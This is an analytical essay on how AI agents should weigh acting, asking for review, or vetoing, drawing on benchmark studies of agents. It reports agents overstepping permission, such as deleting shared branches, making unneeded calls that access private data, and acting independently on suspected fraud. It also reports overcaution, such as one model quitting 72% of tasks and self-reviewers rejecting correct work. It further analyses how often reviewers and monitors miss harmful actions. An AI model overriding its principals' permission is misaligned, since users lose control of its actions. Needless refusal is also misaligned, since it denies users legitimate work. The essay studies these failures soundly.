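These thresholds were not necessarily wrong, because the basic prompt didn't say how bad a wrong decision was compared with asking. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision was four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% the best threshold, it chose correctly in 75.8% of cases with minimal reasoning and 87.1% with more. A small Qwen model trained to write out the calculation scored almost 100%, but when the researchers withheld the stated accuracy, it made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Getting a trustworthy value for p is therefore harder than the arithmetic, which is easy to teach or to leave to ordinary software.

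Real reviewers also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule in which the agent asks for review when its expected loss from acting alone exceeds the expected loss after review plus the loss from asking itself. Suppose the action still has a 10% chance of being wrong after review. With L = 600, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 60 = 62 minutes, so the agent should act alone if p is above about 0.90. A careless reviewer lowers the threshold for acting alone. But an expected loss of about an hour per action is bad either way, so it is usually better to find a more careful reviewer or leave the action undone.

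### Why permission is not part of the sum

An agent's self-review should not treat a lack of permission as just one more way for an action to be wrong, because it could then justify acting without asking. Suppose the agent thinks it 95% likely that "clean up old branches" included the shared server, and an unauthorised deletion is counted as a loss of 30 minutes. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes to ask, so the agent deletes the branches.

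In this calculation, the agent's confidence in its own reading has replaced the user's decision. The colleagues who own the branches never agreed to the price of 30 minutes either. And if permission has a price, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so the more useful a deletion looked, the less the user's decision would matter. Permission should be a separate condition that comes first:

```
if the action is not permitted:    do not act; ask for permission
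else if (1 − p) × L < C:           act
else:                              ask a reviewer first
```

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses the same structure for a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons. A model should treat these prohibitions as limits on the actions it may consider, and not weigh them against possible benefits. One advantage is that a model can always obey all of them at once by doing nothing, as it can with limits on permission. However, the document leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement, so it does not support treating every permission as absolute.

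Permission still involves probability, because someone has to judge whether a vague grant covers an action. But the principal can then decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### Self-review as a veto

An agent may therefore use self-review to narrow or delay what a principal has allowed, but not to widen it. For example, it may remove three branches from a list of 14 approved for deletion, or hold the deletion until a colleague replies, but it may not add another branch. If the sum favours acting, it may also go ahead with a permitted deletion without a second opinion.

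This asymmetry exists because wrongly withholding an action usually causes only a delay. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes this argument for checks by ordinary code. If an action is refused, the agent can fix it and try again, but a wrong action that takes effect unnoticed may be impossible to undo.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simple veto, quitting the task, on 12 models in 144 risky scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house, but the request could refer to more than one person. Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's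 safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer.

The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it looks. Every scenario left out something important, and the simulator was set up to make failure likely, so quitting was often the right choice. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be useless. Most of the agents also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores could not fall much.

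A veto is more useful if it identifies what to do next. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause when a specific condition is missing and state what it is. If someone says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it should make one limited check and hand over if still unsure. If the next step would make a serious commitment that nobody has explicitly approved, it should explain the consequences and request approval. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions but also interfered in 8% to 25% of the authorised scenarios.

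### Emergencies

Suppose an agent monitoring a shop's servers overnight detects a faulty script deleting customer records. The person on call doesn't answer, and nobody has given the agent permission to stop scripts. If the agent follows the rule against acting without permission, the shop loses the records, and everyone will later wish the agent had stopped the script.

Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar case, in which a model discovers during a task that the business it is working for is committing a massive fraud. They accept that the argument for intervening seems compelling. But the model would have to be right that the evidence is conclusive, that intervening is the best response, that the benefits outweigh the risk of error, and that the situation is exceptional. If each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only a 66% chance that all four are. The model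 may also lack context, or someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. They recommend raising concerns or declining to continue, but unlike the rule above, they say independent action may be justified when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high.

The shop's owner could solve much of the problem by granting emergency powers beforehand. For example, the agent might be allowed to pause a script for up to 30 minutes if the script is deleting customer records, as long as it also alerts the person on call. When the agent believed there was an emergency, it would then be using a power that the owner had defined and limited to a step anyone can reverse.

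In some emergencies that nobody foresaw, the rule will do more harm than good. That seems acceptable if agents would mistakenly believe they were in such an emergency much more often than they would actually be in one, but this comparison is a guess and could be wrong.

Stopping an action partway through can also do harm. Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand instead of stopping in the middle. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the harness should trigger the self-review before the move begins.

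### Vague requests

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much private data agents look up without needing it. Its benchmark has 720 test episodes in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools per area. Each request has a precise, a moderately specific and a vague wording, and the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it is the same for all three.

The paper explains unneeded calls with a threshold for an agent that has nobody to ask. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a tool, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when θc⁻ is greater than (1 − θ)c⁺, or

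```
θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)
```

If an agent treats missing a needed tool call as nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, it will call any tool it judges to have more than a 0.1 probability of being needed, including many that probably aren't. A vague request makes more tools seem relevant, so more of them pass this threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure how the models weigh the two errors.

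All seven models called more tools than they needed, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. Making the models' output less random had no detectable effect.

The definition of a needed tool is very strict. When a user says "Give me an update on my finances", only the tool that looks up the checking account balance counts as needed, though many people would also expect to hear about their savings. Human raters judged 340 of the extra calls, imagining that they had made the requests themselves. They wanted 12% of the calls, did not want 71%, and were neutral about the rest. For vague requests, they wanted 16% and did not want 64%. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the problem, especially for vague requests, but most of the extra calls still seem to have been unwanted.

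The researchers then had agents review their own planned calls, a method they call SelfAudit. They tested its parts on the moderately specific and vague requests, with four models that tended to call too many tools:

| What the agent had to do | Tools used per tool needed | Needed tools called | Unneeded calls per 100 needed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.28 | 94% | 134 |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 96% | 146 |
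| Remove unjustified calls | 1.74 | 91% | 83 |
| Justify, then remove | 1.68 | 89% | 79 |

Asking only for justifications made the agents call more tools, probably because a model can generate a justification for almost any call and then make the call on that basis. Requiring the agents to remove calls eliminated 51 unneeded calls and 3 needed ones per 100 needed tools. Adding justifications to the removal step eliminated about 4 more unneeded calls but also 2 more needed ones, a much worse ratio. The completion figures measure only whether the agent called the needed tools, not how many users got a correct answer.

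The review failed to remove unneeded calls when a vague word in the request could justify almost any call. Asked for "the latest" on a user's social media, one agent planned five calls and kept four, including one for the account settings. SelfAudit also made DeepSeek-v3 call 24% more tools, although the model found more of the needed ones too. The prompt asks the agent to plan and remove calls together, so the agent can change the plan as well as shorten it. A harness could prevent this by recording the plan first and allowing the review only to delete calls from it.

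An exact list of permitted tools worked better than any form of self-review, with a ratio of 0.96 and 95% of needed tools called. Adding unneeded tools to the list increased the agents' extra calls roughly in proportion, so even a slightly loose list leads to extra calls. Telling agents to ask about ambiguous requests brought the ratio down to 1.09, but the agents called only 74% of the needed tools. That figure is too pessimistic because nobody answered their questions, and an agent that asked "Which aspect of your trip?" scored zero.

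In Qu and colleagues' study of overeager coding agents, pausing to ask seems to have done little to reduce task completion. Their main benchmark has 500 scenarios and, unlike OverAct, accepts actions that the request only implies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the other three products, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

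With the same model, stating the permitted scope made a difference of 17.1 percentage points in the matched pairs and 2.6 in this larger benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 harmless requests, but it deliberately directed more runs to the scenarios that caused the most overstepping.

### The cost of needless refusals

Askell and Carlsmith say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and models that review their own work can reject a lot of it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

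The wrongful rejections did little damage in that experiment because the model revising the answers ignored 15 of the 18. In the other three cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A binding veto would stop the action every time, so the low damage in such a test is weak evidence of how a gate would perform.

Whether a veto is worth having depends on the size of the loss it prevents. Let w be the share of permitted actions that are wrong, v the share of those that the review stops, f the share of right actions that it stops, and D the cost of a needless stop. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it is worthwhile if

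```
w × v × L > (1 − w) × f × D
```

Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are wrong, and its self-review stops 60% of those but also 35% of the right ones, losing 2 minutes each time it stops a right one. The review breaks even when a wrong action that goes through takes about 22 minutes to repair. It would waste time if mistakes took 5 minutes to repair, but would be well worth having if they destroyed ten hours of work. Critics sometimes derail the rest of a run when they interrupt it, which would increase the time lost per mistaken stop and raise the break-even point.

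It therefore makes sense to review only some actions. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) lets searches and other reads run unchecked. It checks calls that change something, such as a booking or a cancellation. It also checks hand-offs, looking for troubleshooting steps the agent has not done.

### What self-review adds to another check

Many agents already have a separate reviewer, so the practical question is how many more harmful actions a self-review would stop. If 20 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer with the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode (0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives) would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and miss 3.4 of the 20 harmful ones on average.

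Now add a self-review that misses 40% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. These two figures are invented. The number of harmful actions that pass both checks depends on how far their misses coincide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the formula for two models' shared errors, which works equally well for misses:

```
both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))
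```

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two checks' false-negative rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0. The upper limit is 17%, the false-negative rate of the better check alone.

| Relation between the misses | Both miss | Harmful actions that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| ρ = 0.26 | 11.6% | 2.3 |
| ρ = 0.36 | 13.4% | 2.7 |
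| Coincide as far as possible (ρ ≈ 0.55) | 17.0% | 3.4 |

The two middle values are correlations the paper measured between different models' judgements of whether statements were true, which were read from the models' internal activity. The average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If these values applied here, using a model from a different family would stop about one more harmful action in every 27,000 proposals.

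Self-review therefore stops between zero and two more harmful actions. If its false alarms are independent of the reviewer's, it also blocks about 497 more harmless actions. At 2 minutes each, that is about 490 minutes for each harmful action stopped if the misses are independent, and about 920 minutes if ρ is 0.26. This self-review would be worth adding only if the average harmful action did damage equivalent to at least a day's work.

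Models are especially likely to miss the same permission problems. In the OverAct tests, the seven models tended to call the same unneeded tools. For an average pair of models, about 76% of the tools that either one called unnecessarily were called unnecessarily by both. A second review can still help, since two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their findings in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), though that overlap doesn't measure how many problems both reviews missed.

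Self-review adds most when the agent has evidence that the reviewer lacks. In Claude Code, for example, an agent might read that three of the 14 branches it is about to delete are unmerged. The reviewer doesn't normally see that output and would have allowed the deletion, but the agent could stop it. The agent has no such advantage in judging whether the user meant the shared server.

### Four types of action

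The table below applies these rules to four types of action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should define high-impact actions by tool or type of operation, instead of leaving the model to guess. Policy should also determine which row of the table an action belongs in, because an agent that could reclassify an irreversible action as reversible could release it on its own judgement.

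| Type of action | Example | What self-review may do | What else the action needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and contained | Deleting a merged branch on the user's own machine | Release, change or drop the action | A grant that covers it |
| Reversible but shared | Deleting a merged branch from the shared server | Release the action if the expected loss, including colleagues' time, is below the cost of asking; otherwise hold it | A grant that covers the shared server, and a record that lets colleagues undo the deletion |
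| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of an unmerged branch | Withhold the action or warn the user, but never release it | A grant, and approval of this exact deletion by a person or a separate reviewer |
| Outside the grant | Deleting any branch on a server the user has not included | Stop, and explain which permission is missing | A new grant from someone entitled to give it |
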